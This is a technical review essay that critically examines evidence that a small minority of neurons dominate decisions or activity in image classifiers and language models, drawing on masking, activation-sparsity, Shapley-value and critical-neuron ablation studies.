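In the digit network, masking the top fifth of the selected neurons, about 2.6 percent of each layer, changed 99 percent of the predictions. This seems at first to be strong evidence that the high-scoring neurons produce the decision.

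Xie and colleagues didn't mask random sets of equal size, so their experiments don't directly show whether masking any 2.6 percent would have had the same effect. The change rates of nearly 100 percent are partial evidence that it would not. If masking had simply wrecked the network, so that it gave the same class for every image, about one prediction in ten would have stayed the same by chance. The masking must therefore have worked against the original class in particular, which random damage would not be expected to do.

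The low change rates for "all other neurons" are less impressive than they look. Masking a silent neuron changes nothing, because its activation is already zero, and masking a neuron with negative relevance tends to help the original answer. There is also a circularity, because Xie and colleagues selected neurons for their support of the predicted class. If a network classifies a picture as a cat and researchers then mask every neuron except those that favoured "cat", the answer will probably stay "cat", even if the network can no longer tell cats from dogs. Even so, masking the other 48 percent of neurons in the ImageNet network changed 13.9 percent of its predictions, so some low-scoring neurons did matter.

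In the 12-layer network, masking all the selected neurons changed every prediction, but masking the top fifth of them changed only 9.13 percent. The changes from masking each fifth separately add up to 23 percent, so at least 77 percent of the images kept their prediction whichever fifth was masked. Redundancy seems to describe this better than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that all the selected neurons are important in this network, because the remaining four fifths can usually compensate for the missing one. A relevance ranking does not show this redundancy, because it scores each neuron with all the others still in place.

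### Whether the same neurons come out on top

Xie and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test images from each class and compared the neurons selected for pairs of images. They measured overlap as the number of neurons selected for both images divided by the number selected for at least one. At α = 0.8, the average overlap was between 55 and 63 percent for two images of the same class and between 26 and 42 percent for two images of different classes.

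These percentages need a baseline, because large sets overlap by chance. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $w$ of a layer overlap by about $w/(2-w)$. For the digit network that is 7 percent, and the actual overlap between classes was 39 percent, so some neurons there rank highly for many different digits. For the ImageNet network the chance overlap is already 35 percent, and the actual figure was 42. Its large selections share little more across classes than random sets would. (The baseline assumes that every layer contributes the same percentage of its neurons. If the percentages vary, it is somewhat higher.)

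Xie and colleagues built a fixed set of neurons for each class from those selected for more than 60 percent of the class's training images. These sets made up 14 to 17 percent of a layer in four of the networks and 42 percent in the ImageNet network. Masking the same set for every image of the class changed between 94 and nearly 100 percent of the predictions. This is some evidence that the same minority of neurons dominates decisions within a class, but much weaker evidence that one minority does so across all classes.

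A stricter version of this test on the 12-layer network masked only the neurons selected for more than 90 percent of a class's images. These made up 4.1 percent of a layer on average, and masking them changed 91 percent of the predictions. Masking the top fifth of each image's own selection, which is about the same size at 4.2 percent of a layer, changed only 9 percent. The difference may come from where the neurons are. The top fifth takes the same proportion of the selected neurons in every layer, while the neurons common to a whole class may lie mostly in a few late layers, where masking them leaves no alternative route. This is a guess, because Xie and colleagues don't report how the neurons are distributed over layers.

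### A ranking curve for rare words

Studies of language models report ranking curves, histograms and selected sets of neurons, but seldom report what share of the total relevance those neurons hold. The clearest claim of a power law concerns words that are rare in the training data. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons with an unusually strong effect on such words in the Pythia and GPT-2 families of small language models. They replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average and recorded the size of the change in the model's loss, whether it rose or fell. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They used about 25,000 tokens of web text and kept only correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary.

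This score measures an actual effect, so it avoids the approximations of an attribution method. When Liu and colleagues plotted it against the neurons' ranks on logarithmic axes, the curve had three parts:

- The top 1.7 percent of neurons form a plateau, with more influence than a straight line through the next part would predict.
- About 11 percent follow a roughly straight line, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a power law.
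- The remaining 87.4 percent fall away faster than that line.

The plateau was absent early in training and grew as training went on. This is good evidence that influence is unequal, but Liu and colleagues don't report what share of the total any of the three groups holds, so we can't tell from the curve whether the split is 80/20.

The power law itself is also doubtful. It covers the ranks from 1.7 to 12.6 percent, only about a sevenfold range. Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes, a method Clauset and colleagues warn about, and did not compare it with any other distribution. They placed the boundaries with an algorithm that looks for changes in slope, so the middle section was bound to be fairly straight. Scores drawn from an exponential distribution also give a curve that is nearly flat at the top, then slopes gently, then drops steeply. Its slope would roughly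 double between the two boundaries, whereas Liu and colleagues describe theirs as approximately uniform. This favours a power law, but they would need a formal comparison to settle the question.

They also suggest that the specialisation is connected to heavy-tailed weights. For groups of neurons, they computed the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights and estimated a tail exponent, where a lower exponent means a heavier tail. The exponents were between 1.6 and 4.3 for rare-token groups and between 6.4 and 9.3 for random groups, a large difference that appears in all five models. But the estimator, which is the formula Clauset and colleagues use in the first of their three steps, returns an exponent for any set of positive numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. A heavy tail in the weights is also different from a heavy tail in relevance.

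Finally, the results cover only the last feed-forward layer, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A few neurons could dominate that layer for rare words without dominating it for common words or dominating the whole model.

### Relevance to another neuron

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked what determines whether a single neuron fires, instead of what determines the model's output. In a language model, each feed-forward neuron receives the summed outputs of all earlier neurons and attention units. An earlier unit $s$ affects neuron $i$ through its activation $c_s$ and through how well the vector it writes, $u_s$, lines up with the neuron's input weights $w_i$. Knittel and Pfister used the variance of this contribution over many texts as the relevance score:

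$$R_{s\to i}=(w_i\cdot u_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c_s),$$

where $c_s$ has first been rescaled in the way the model normalises its inputs. An earlier unit therefore scores highly if it is well aligned with the neuron and its activation varies a lot. A unit with a large but constant activation scores nothing, because its average can replace it without loss.

In one study, the highest-scoring earlier units were kept for every feed-forward neuron in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the others were replaced with their averages. The test was whether the resulting input could still distinguish the occasions when the neuron was clearly active. With only 5 percent of the earlier units kept, accuracy stayed above 0.9 in most layers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

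Unlike Xie and colleagues, they included a random control. In the middle layers, keeping a random 25 percent of the earlier units gave an accuracy of only about 0.7 to 0.86. The units chosen by ranking therefore matter more than random ones, and redundancy alone can't explain the result.

Each neuron has its own list of relevant earlier units, and a unit that is useless to one neuron may be essential to another, so this result doesn't show that 5 percent of a model's neurons determine nearly all of its output. Knittel and Pfister also tried a single list for all neurons, which ranked the earlier units by variance alone. It did markedly worse than the separate lists, as expected if different neurons depend on different units. When they applied the separate lists in all layers at once, the advantage over the single list began to shrink at between 5 and 25 percent of units kept, depending on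 the model.

They don't report shares of the total score, and such shares would be hard to interpret anyway. The score is a variance, so if one unit's contribution fluctuates ten times as much as another's, its score is a hundred times as high. Shares of the total score would therefore make the contributions look much more concentrated than shares based on their typical sizes would.

### How widely relevance spreads on different texts

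Le used the effective number of neurons to choose examples for instruction tuning, the training stage in which a language model learns to follow requests. For each of about 100,000 examples, Le computed relevances with a version of LRP adapted to language models, then calculated the effective number from the positive relevances and called it "effective relevance support". Le selected the 30,000 examples with the widest spread of relevance as the training set.

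Le doesn't publish the effective numbers, so they can't be compared with the widths from image classifiers. But the selections show how much the spread depends on the text. For the Qwen2-1.5B model, examples about understanding tables were three times as common in the selection as in the full collection, mathematics examples were 1.8 times as common, and examples about safety and refusing requests were only 0.02 times as common. Relevance was evidently spread over more units for tables than for refusals. Example length may explain part of this difference, because Le adds up relevance over all the tokens of an example before measuring its spread. A long text can therefore have a wide spread even if relevance is concentrated on a few units at each token.

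How widely relevance is spread also depends on the model. Le repeated the selection with three models. The selections made with the smaller and larger Qwen2 models shared 53 percent of their examples, but the one made with Llama-3.2-1B shared only 31 and 35 percent with them. Two random selections of 30,000 examples from 100,000 would share about 30 percent. Texts with widely spread relevance in one model family are therefore hardly more likely than other texts to have it in another.

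The strength of relevance was almost unrelated to its spread in the two Qwen2 models. When Le ranked the examples by average positive relevance, the correlation with the ranking by spread was −0.09 and 0.14 in these models, and 0.49 in the Llama model. Choosing training data by spread had a modest advantage over choosing it at random. Over three models and five benchmarks, its average rank among six methods was 2.27, against 2.73 for random selection.

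### The choice of unit

Le's figures are for the output channels of each feed-forward layer, not its hidden neurons, and this choice matters a great deal. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of unit in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb form, as in "The secretaries near the cars *have*" rather than "*has*". They scored every unit by its contribution to the difference between the model's outputs for the two forms, and averaged the scores over 300 pairs of sentences.

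The hidden neurons had a wider spread of scores and more extreme values than the feed-forward outputs, the attention outputs or the running sum that connects the layers, probably because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. The outputs mix all the hidden neurons, so one neuron's large contribution is spread across thousands of channels. In line with this, Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many output channels as hidden neurons to reproduce the model's behaviour on the task.

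Their evidence for the wider spread is a set of histograms. They don't report the share held by the top neurons or a Gini coefficient, and they don't fit a distribution to the tail. For the sentences about secretaries, they list individual scores, which fall from 0.516 for the leading neuron to 0.197 for the tenth and 0.033 at the end of the list. Without the total over all neurons, these scores can't be converted into shares.

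The list also illustrates how the percentage selected depends on what is counted. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at different words as different units. One neuron in layer 19 appears three times, with a score of 0.151 at the subject noun, 0.037 at the preposition after it and 0.091 at the noun just before the verb. The model has about 459,000 hidden neurons, so a sentence of six tokens has 2.75 million units. If each selected unit is a different neuron, the percentage of units selected is a sixth of the percentage of neurons selected.

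Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons, out of 459,000, that scored highly for every set of prompts and at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because neurons that are always active seemed uninformative about any particular task. The 12 are the closest thing in their results to a fixed group of highly relevant neurons, but the paper doesn't report how much relevance the group held.

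Other neurons score highly only on specific inputs. When the model added two numbers below 100, one neuron in layer 28 had an average score of 3.67 percent if the answer ended in 2, and 0.00 percent otherwise. Averaged over all the sums, its score would be about 0.37 percent, so it would look unimportant.

### The choice of layer and attribution method

The type of unit also affects where the top units are. Arora and colleagues counted how many of the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units came from each layer. The top hidden neurons were spread fairly evenly through the model, but the top feed-forward outputs were heavily concentrated in the last two layers. A ranking of outputs across the whole model would therefore find a dominant minority made up mostly of units from late layers. Xie and colleagues instead report averages that give every layer equal weight, which can hide differences between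 layers. An average width of 27 percent could come from layers that all have a width of 27 percent, or from some at 5 percent and others at 50.

Attribution methods disagree even when the model, task and units are the same. Arora and colleagues scored neurons first with integrated gradients, a close relative of conductance, and then with RelP, a relative of LRP. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for a given input, so it needs only a single gradient. Fewer neurons were needed to reproduce the model's behaviour when they were selected with RelP than with integrated gradients. Using integrated gradients alone would therefore have given a higher count of important neurons.

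One detail of RelP shows how easily the scores can go wrong. Many recent language models have gated feed-forward layers, which compute two versions of each hidden neuron from the same input and multiply them. Once RelP has fixed the nonlinear part, doubling the input multiplies the result by four. For such a function, input times gradient gives twice the true output:

$$x\,\frac{d}{dx}\left(kx^2\right)=2kx^2 .$$

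RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication. Without this correction, relevance would double each time it passed backwards through a gated layer, so after ten of them it would be 1,024 times too large. Early layers would seem to dominate the model only because of this doubling.

Researchers can test which attribution method is better, at least for larger components. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark in which each method scores either attention heads and whole feed-forward layers or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones and measures how far the result departs from the full model. Zero would be a perfect match no matter how many are kept, and random selection had an average departure of 0.74. The eight attribution methods ranged from 0.08, which RelP and one other method achieved, to 0.59, which is not far from random selection. Part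 of that range comes from differences in what the methods score and how they replace the parts that aren't kept.

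## How often neurons fire

Much of the evidence behind the "twenty to thirty percent" figure for language models comes from counts of how often each neuron fires, not from measurements of relevance. Engineers collect these counts because a neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the next layer, so a computer can skip its weights and produce the answer faster.

### When a neuron counts as active

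Activation sparsity means that only a small share of a layer's neurons are active on any one input. With ReLU, a neuron is inactive when it outputs exactly zero. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted the zeros in two language models that use squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output. In Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters, 92.7 percent of the feed-forward activations were zero, and the share was at least 91.8 percent in each of 256 batches of text. In the other model, which has 162 million parameters, about half the activations were zero at the start of training, as expected with random weights. The share soon rose to 82 percent, although the training objective did not reward zeros.

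Most current language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a gated function called SwiGLU instead. Each neuron computes two numbers from the layer's input, $u$ and $g$, and outputs

$$u\cdot\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}} .$$

The fraction behaves much like ReLU for large positive $g$, but for negative $g$ it is small without being zero. At $g=-5$ it is −0.03. Practically every neuron therefore outputs something on every token, and "active" needs a cutoff. Researchers have chosen quite different ones:

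- Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, measured the length of the vector that each neuron adds to its layer's output. When they dropped the weakest 70 percent of neurons on each token in LLaMA-2 7B, the dropped vectors summed to about a fifth of the length of the layer's output, and performance fell by about 1 percent.
- Song and colleagues counted the neurons that a model can skip on each token with less than a 1 percent effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. These made up 43 percent of the neurons in LLaMA2-13B and 53 percent in Yi-34B. For OPT-30B, which uses ReLU, they counted exact zeros and got 97 percent.
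- Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, looked for the largest percentage of activations that they could zero on each token while keeping 99 percent of the model's accuracy. Averaged over nine tasks, this was 50 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters), 74 percent in the largest (27 billion) and 52 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. It also varied considerably from task to task.

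Strong activation sparsity doesn't require a power law. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept only the largest 30 percent of SwiGLU activations for each token, and perplexity rose by less than 3 percent in most of the models. The activations they plotted roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. They calculate that under an ideal Laplace distribution, the top 30 percent of activations hold 88 percent of the sum of squares. The absolute values of a Laplace variable are exponentially distributed, so by the formula given earlier, the same activations hold only 66 percent of the sum of absolute values.

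Training can also change how many neurons are active. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose gated layers use ReLU. On average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active on a token. Adding a mild penalty on large activations reduced that average to below 30, but accuracy on seven tasks only fell from 46.4 to 46.2 percent. The number of active neurons is therefore a poor guide to how many a task requires.

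The number of active neurons in the penalised model also varied widely between tokens. In many layers, the token with the most active neurons had more than ten times the average. Fragments of web addresses activated the fewest neurons, and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most.

### PowerInfer's count

A model can have few active neurons on every token without having a small group of neurons that does most of the firing, because different tokens may activate different neurons, as in the ten-neuron network described earlier. To find such a group, researchers have to count how often each neuron fires over many tokens.

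In 2023, Song and colleagues ranked the neurons in three models by how often they fired on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text. They did this for PowerInfer, their system for running large models on a home computer. The table gives the percentage of neurons that produced 80 percent of all firings.

| Model | Activation function | Whole model | A single feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | ReLU | 17% | 26% |
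| LLaMA2-70B | ReGLU | 26% | 43% |
| LLaMA2-70B | SwiGLU | 75% | 69% |
| If all neurons fired equally often | any | 80% | 80% |

The popular figure fits the models with ReLU or ReGLU (SwiGLU with ReLU in the gate) if you count across the whole model. In the SwiGLU version, the firings are spread almost evenly.

The two LLaMA2 versions are the most useful comparison because they share a design apart from the activation function. But they also differ in training. Zhang and colleagues made such ReGLU versions by replacing the activation function in the finished model and training it further on about 5 billion tokens. Their 70-billion-parameter version lost about six points of average accuracy, which they attribute to too little extra training.

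Arithmetic explains part of the gap between the activation functions. A neuron can fire at most once per token. If the average neuron fires on a fraction $r$ of tokens, the busiest fraction $p$ of neurons can produce at most $p/r$ of all firings, so 80 percent of the firings need at least $0.8r$ of the neurons. In LLaMA2-13B, about 57 percent of the neurons are active on a token by Song and colleagues' cutoff, so producing 80 percent of the firings takes at least 46 percent of them. For OPT-30B, with 3 percent active, the minimum is 2.4 percent. An 80/20 split in firing counts is possible only if the average neuron fires on no more than a quarter of tokens. A stricter cutoff would lower $r$ for SwiGLU and might reveal a busy minority.

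Pooling the layers also makes OPT-30B as a whole look more concentrated than a single block. In the first 24 of its 48 layers, fewer than 1 percent of neurons are active on a token, so most firings come from the later half. In the SwiGLU version, the single block is slightly more concentrated than the whole model, which can happen if that block isn't typical.

### Model size and the power law

Zhang and colleagues repeated the count on other models. They trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters in the same way except for the activation function, and found no clear minority of neurons that fired far more often than the rest. They did find such a minority in some layers of models with about 7 billion parameters. In the lower layers of a 6-billion-parameter OPT model, for instance, the 20 percent of neurons that fired most often accounted for more than 80 percent of activations. They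 suggest that small models may be too small to develop such neurons, but say that they don't fully understand the difference. Other developers trained the larger models on different data, so size is only one possible explanation.

Song and colleagues say their firing counts follow a power law. Their evidence is a set of cumulative curves, but an 80/20 split can arise without a power law. The tail of the distribution also can't extend indefinitely, because no neuron can fire on more than 100 percent of tokens.

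Zhang and Sui (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective*, derive the power law from the assumption that neurons which have fired often are more likely to fire again. In their model, if neuron $i$ has fired on $D_i$ training examples, its chance of firing on the next one is proportional to $D_i+b$, where the constant $b$ lets neurons that have not yet fired do so. The proportion of neurons that have fired on $k$ examples then falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

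This isn't the Pareto law of wealth. The curve falls so slowly that it needs a maximum count, which Zhang and Sui supply, and so it has no tail beyond that point. If the maximum is large, the top share is

$$T(p)=1-(1-p)^{(2-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)} .$$

This means that the 20 percent of neurons that fire most often produce 36 percent of the firings when $\alpha$ is close to 0, 49 percent when it is 0.5 and 80 percent when it is 0.84. The theory is therefore compatible with almost any degree of concentration.

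The derivation is also flawed because it balances neurons whose count rises from $k$ to $k+1$ against neurons whose count falls from $k+1$ to $k$, but a count of past firings can never fall. In the simplest case of the same assumption, where $b=1$ and one neuron fires per example, every possible division of the firings among the neurons is equally likely. This again gives the exponential distribution, in which the top fifth of neurons account for 52 percent of the firings.

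### Whether the same neurons stay busy

PowerInfer relies on the same neurons firing most often from task to task. Song and colleagues found that the 20 percent of neurons that fired most often overlapped by more than 90 percent across tasks involving knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning. Two random sets of that size would overlap by 20 percent.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* that neuron activity is much less stable while a model is running. In LLaMA2-70B, about 52 percent of the neurons they initially classed as busy changed their activity during inference. A fixed division into busy and idle neurons performed 1.63 times worse than an ideal division that changed with the text. In two other models, the sets of active neurons were more than 90 percent similar for neighbouring tokens, but only about 70 percent similar for tokens more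 than ten apart.

Both results can be true because Song and colleagues compared totals over whole datasets. A neuron can have the same total in two datasets and still be inactive for long stretches of each. A fixed list of neurons can therefore be right on average but wrong for the paragraph the model is currently writing.

The cutoff also affects how many active neurons stay active from one token to the next. Zhang and colleagues set theirs so high that only about 5 percent of neurons counted as active. In one layer of their squared-ReLU model, 7 percent of neurons were active, and about 30 percent of those had also been active on the previous token. In another layer, where 2 percent were active, the overlap was about 5 percent. Both overlaps are above chance but far below 90 percent.

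The evidence is mixed for a more recent SwiGLU model, Llama 3.2 3B. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) ranked its neurons by activation size instead of by a count, using 100 prompts each from question answering, summarisation and translation. The top 40 percent of neurons overlapped by 68 to 72 percent between pairs of tasks, compared with 40 percent for random sets, and by about 60 percent across all three, compared with 16 percent. The tasks therefore seem to share a core set of neurons.

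But Kabakibo and colleagues also report that the top 40 percent of neurons overlap by only 24 to 26 percent between tasks, and take this as evidence that each task has its own neurons. Random sets of that size would overlap by 25 percent if they divided the shared neurons by all the neurons in either set. If they divided by the size of one set, the reported overlap is below chance. They don't explain how the same kind of comparison produced both results, so the 24 to 26 percent is weak evidence for task-specific neurons.

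Stability also seems to depend on depth. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compares the 500 most active neurons for different academic subjects in several layers of a model. Nearly all pairs of subjects shared many of these neurons in layer 5. In layers 15 and 25, similar subjects still shared many, but dissimilar ones shared far fewer. The overlap rose again in layer 35.

### Firing often and mattering

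PowerInfer runs the neurons that fire most often on the fast graphics processor and the rest on the CPU, so frequency is the right measure for its purpose. It keeps the rarely active neurons, so its speed isn't evidence that a model could do without them.

A small example shows how far frequency and importance can differ. Suppose we run a model on 100 inputs, and it answers "yes" whenever its output is above zero. Neuron A fires on every input and always adds 3. Neuron B fires on only two and adds 4 each time. The rest of the network adds −1 on 50 inputs and −5 on the other 50, which include the two on which B fires. The model answers "yes" on the first 50 inputs, where the output is −1 + 3 = 2, and on B's two, where it is −5 + 3 + 4 = 2, for a total of 52.

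Neuron A produces 100 of the two neurons' 102 firings, or 98 percent. Yet replacing its activation with its average changes nothing, because A always adds the same amount. Replacing B's contribution with its average of 0.08 changes the output to "no" on both inputs where B fires, so B determines the decision in those cases even though it produces only 2 percent of the firings.

Neuron A matters, because setting it to zero would turn all 52 "yes" answers into "no". But an engineer could delete it and add a constant 3 to the output without changing the network's behavior, whereas no constant could replace B.

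Relevance scores don't necessarily correct for this. Activation times gradient gives A a score of 3 on every input and B an average score of 0.08, so it ranks them in the same order as the firing counts. Scores based on variation reverse the order. The variance that Knittel and Pfister use is 0 for A and 0.31 for B. Liu, Wang and Li measured the change in loss for rare words when they replaced a neuron's activation with its average. That change would also be zero for A, because its activation is always equal to its average.

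Real models contain neurons like B. Besides the neuron for sums ending in 2, Arora and colleagues found one in Llama 3.1 8B whose average score was 5.00 percent when the target was "big" and 0.00 percent otherwise.

Steady neurons can still matter. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) examines the instruction-tuned version of the same model, in which Arora and colleagues had set aside 12 always-active neurons as uninformative. The neurons it identifies as "keystones" have unusually high activations that vary little across tokens from four very different prompts. A steady contribution can be essential to everything computed after it, as A's was, even though it carries no information about the particular input.

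## Removing neurons to see what breaks

To test whether highly ranked neurons matter, researchers remove (ablate) them from the top of the ranking down and measure how well the network still performs. They also remove random sets of the same size, because removing enough neurons will damage any network. If removing the top-ranked neurons does far more damage than removing random ones, the highly ranked neurons do matter.

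Comparing the removal of top-ranked neurons with the removal of random ones gives different results depending on how the random ones are chosen. Neurons drawn from the whole network may come mostly from large layers where losing a few has little effect, while the top-ranked ones are in a small layer where it has a large effect. A fairer control removes the same number of random neurons, of the same kind and from the same layers. Even then, the experiment shows only that the network depends on the top-ranked neurons for something, which may not be choosing the answer.

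### Deleting neurons from image classifiers

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes experiments in which a DeepMind team deleted single neurons, then increasingly large groups, from image classifiers. Networks that could classify new images withstood much more deletion than networks that had only memorised their training images. Heavy reliance on a few neurons was therefore associated with memorisation, which counts against the idea that a network performs well because a few neurons dominate it.

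The team also tested whether selective neurons, such as a "cat neuron" that is active only for pictures of cats, matter more than others. They found little relationship between how selective a neuron was and how much deleting it hurt overall performance. But overall performance can hide a neuron's importance for one class. If one image in ten shows a cat, deleting a neuron that the network needs only for cats can lower accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

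Random deletion can also miss a small critical group. Suppose a network fails only when three particular neurons are all missing. Deleting a random 10 percent of the neurons removes all three only about once in a thousand attempts ($0.1^3$), so nearly every trial would miss the network's dependence on them.

### Sharing credit among neurons

Deleting neurons one at a time has the opposite weakness, because another neuron may compensate for the deleted one. Suppose neuron A adds 3 to a network's performance, and neuron B is a backup that adds 2, but only when A is missing. Deleting A lowers performance from 3 to 2, and deleting B changes nothing. The two effects add up to 1, although deleting both neurons lowers performance by 3.

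Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, solve this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set $S$ are working. Switch on all $n$ neurons one by one in some order, and note how much performance rises when neuron $i$ joins the set $P$ of those already on. The Shapley value is the average of this rise over all possible orders:

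$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[V(P\cup\{i\})-V(P)\big].$$

In the example, A adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after B, so its value is 2. B adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after A, so its value is 1. The values add up to 3, the difference between the working network and one with both neurons deleted.

No one can try every order in a real network, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled orders at random and spent most of the computation on the neurons that might rank near the top. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, an image classifier with thousands of filters. These filters are necessary, but a filter that merely keeps the network running would also receive a high Shapley value, because the other filters contribute little to accuracy without it.

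### Collapse after three neurons

Removing even fewer neurons can break a language model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, looking for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse.

Their method needs only one short text. They added strong random noise to the model's input 100 times and measured how much each neuron's activation changed. If $A_s$ is the activation of neuron $s$ on the clean text and $A_{i,s}$ its activation on the $i$-th noisy copy, the neuron's score is

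$$\mathrm{Imp}(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s-A_{i,s}\right|,\qquad K=100.$$

They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, one more at a time, until the model's perplexity on the text was at least ten times its original value. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the next token. A model that spread its probability evenly over $V$ tokens would have a perplexity of $V$.

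Six of the 21 models broke after only three neurons were removed, and the most resistant broke after 45. The table lists some of the models, with their perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
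| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract links that rise to a model with 72 billion parameters. In the 72-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, which is still a complete collapse. The 32-billion-parameter model only just crossed the tenfold threshold. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise instead, masking 1,000 neurons in that model was not enough.

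For three models of about 70 billion parameters, they masked up to 1,000 random neurons and averaged ten trials. Perplexity rose only gradually. Masking the top 1,000 neurons ranked by activation size or by gradient also did far less damage than masking the top three to seven under the new ranking. In smaller models, they ran 100 random trials for particular parts of the network. Masking 1,000 random neurons in one part of Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity from 18 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Some random sets must therefore have done far more damage than others, and ten trials could easily miss the worst ones.

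*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports that masking the 90 steadily active "keystone" neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reduced the scores on four benchmarks to zero. Masking about 1,400 random neurons left the scores nearly unchanged. Bringing all four scores to zero required masking about 144,000 random neurons, more than a tenth of the total. Masking 90 random neurons from any one type of weight matrix also did little damage.

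### What the billion counts

Qin and colleagues report that the 72-billion-parameter model has over 1.1 billion neurons, but they never explain how they count them. The model has only about 2.4 million feed-forward hidden neurons (80 layers of 29,568 each). Their figures also imply about 226 million neurons for Llama-3-8B, which has 459,000 feed-forward hidden neurons. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* includes attention neurons and still counts only 1.2 million in a model with the same dimensions as Llama-3-8B.

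For four of the models, which have between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the implied totals are all about 165 times the number of outputs from the attention and feed-forward weight matrices. Qin and colleagues may have counted every neuron again at each token of a text about 165 tokens long, but they describe their text as having 30 tokens. In slides for a 2026 conference, they call the same rate a share of the model's parameters, which can't be right either, since three out of 72 billion would be a far smaller share.

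The masked neurons were mostly in the down-projection, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, which turns the hidden neurons' activations into the layer's output. The critical neurons therefore seem to be output channels, not hidden neurons. The 72-billion-parameter model has about 655,000 such channels, so three are about one in 220,000. That share is still tiny, but it is more than a thousand times as large as three out of 1.1 billion.

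### The same collapse in vision-language models

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, repeated the experiment on two models that describe pictures. Each has a vision encoder to process the image, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a part that connects the two. The researchers scored the neurons on 300 images from each of ten categories, such as dogs, cars and cups, and tested on 100 others per category. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity rose at least tenfold in one step of masking and its descriptions matched the pictures no better than chance.

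Removing four down-projection neurons was enough in LLaVA-1.5, and the same four worked for every category. InstructBLIP required removing between 1,000 and 14,400, depending on the category. The largest set is 11 percent of the language model's down-projection outputs, though Lu and colleagues describe such sets as a small fraction of the model's parameters. Removing random sets of the same size had a negligible effect in both models.

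The gap between the two models may come partly from how their neurons were scored. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, but multiplied activation by gradient for InstructBLIP. When a neuron's activation is very large, the output can stay nearly the same until that activation is almost zero, and a gradient score would rank such a neuron low. InstructBLIP might therefore also have a few critical neurons that this ranking missed.

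Masking other parts produced a different kind of failure. When Lu and colleagues masked 17 to 30 percent of LLaVA's vision encoder, the model could still write, with perplexity rising no more than about fivefold, but its descriptions stopped matching the pictures.

### Super weights and massive activations

Removing a single weight can sometimes do as much damage as removing a few neurons. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one parameter could raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such parameters super weights and found that these weights produce rare, very large activations.

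In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already studied such activations in the running sum that connects a model's layers. Each token has its own vector in this sum, and each layer adds to it. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at a middle layer, with a median size of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is about 2,600. The massive ones occur in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

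The locations of LLaVA's four critical neurons suggest that they handle these same activations. Lu and colleagues found two of them in the second layer and two in the thirty-first layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model, which is derived from LLaMA2-7B. The first pair probably creates the two massive coordinates, and the second pair may help remove them before the model produces its output. Lu and colleagues don't test this connection.

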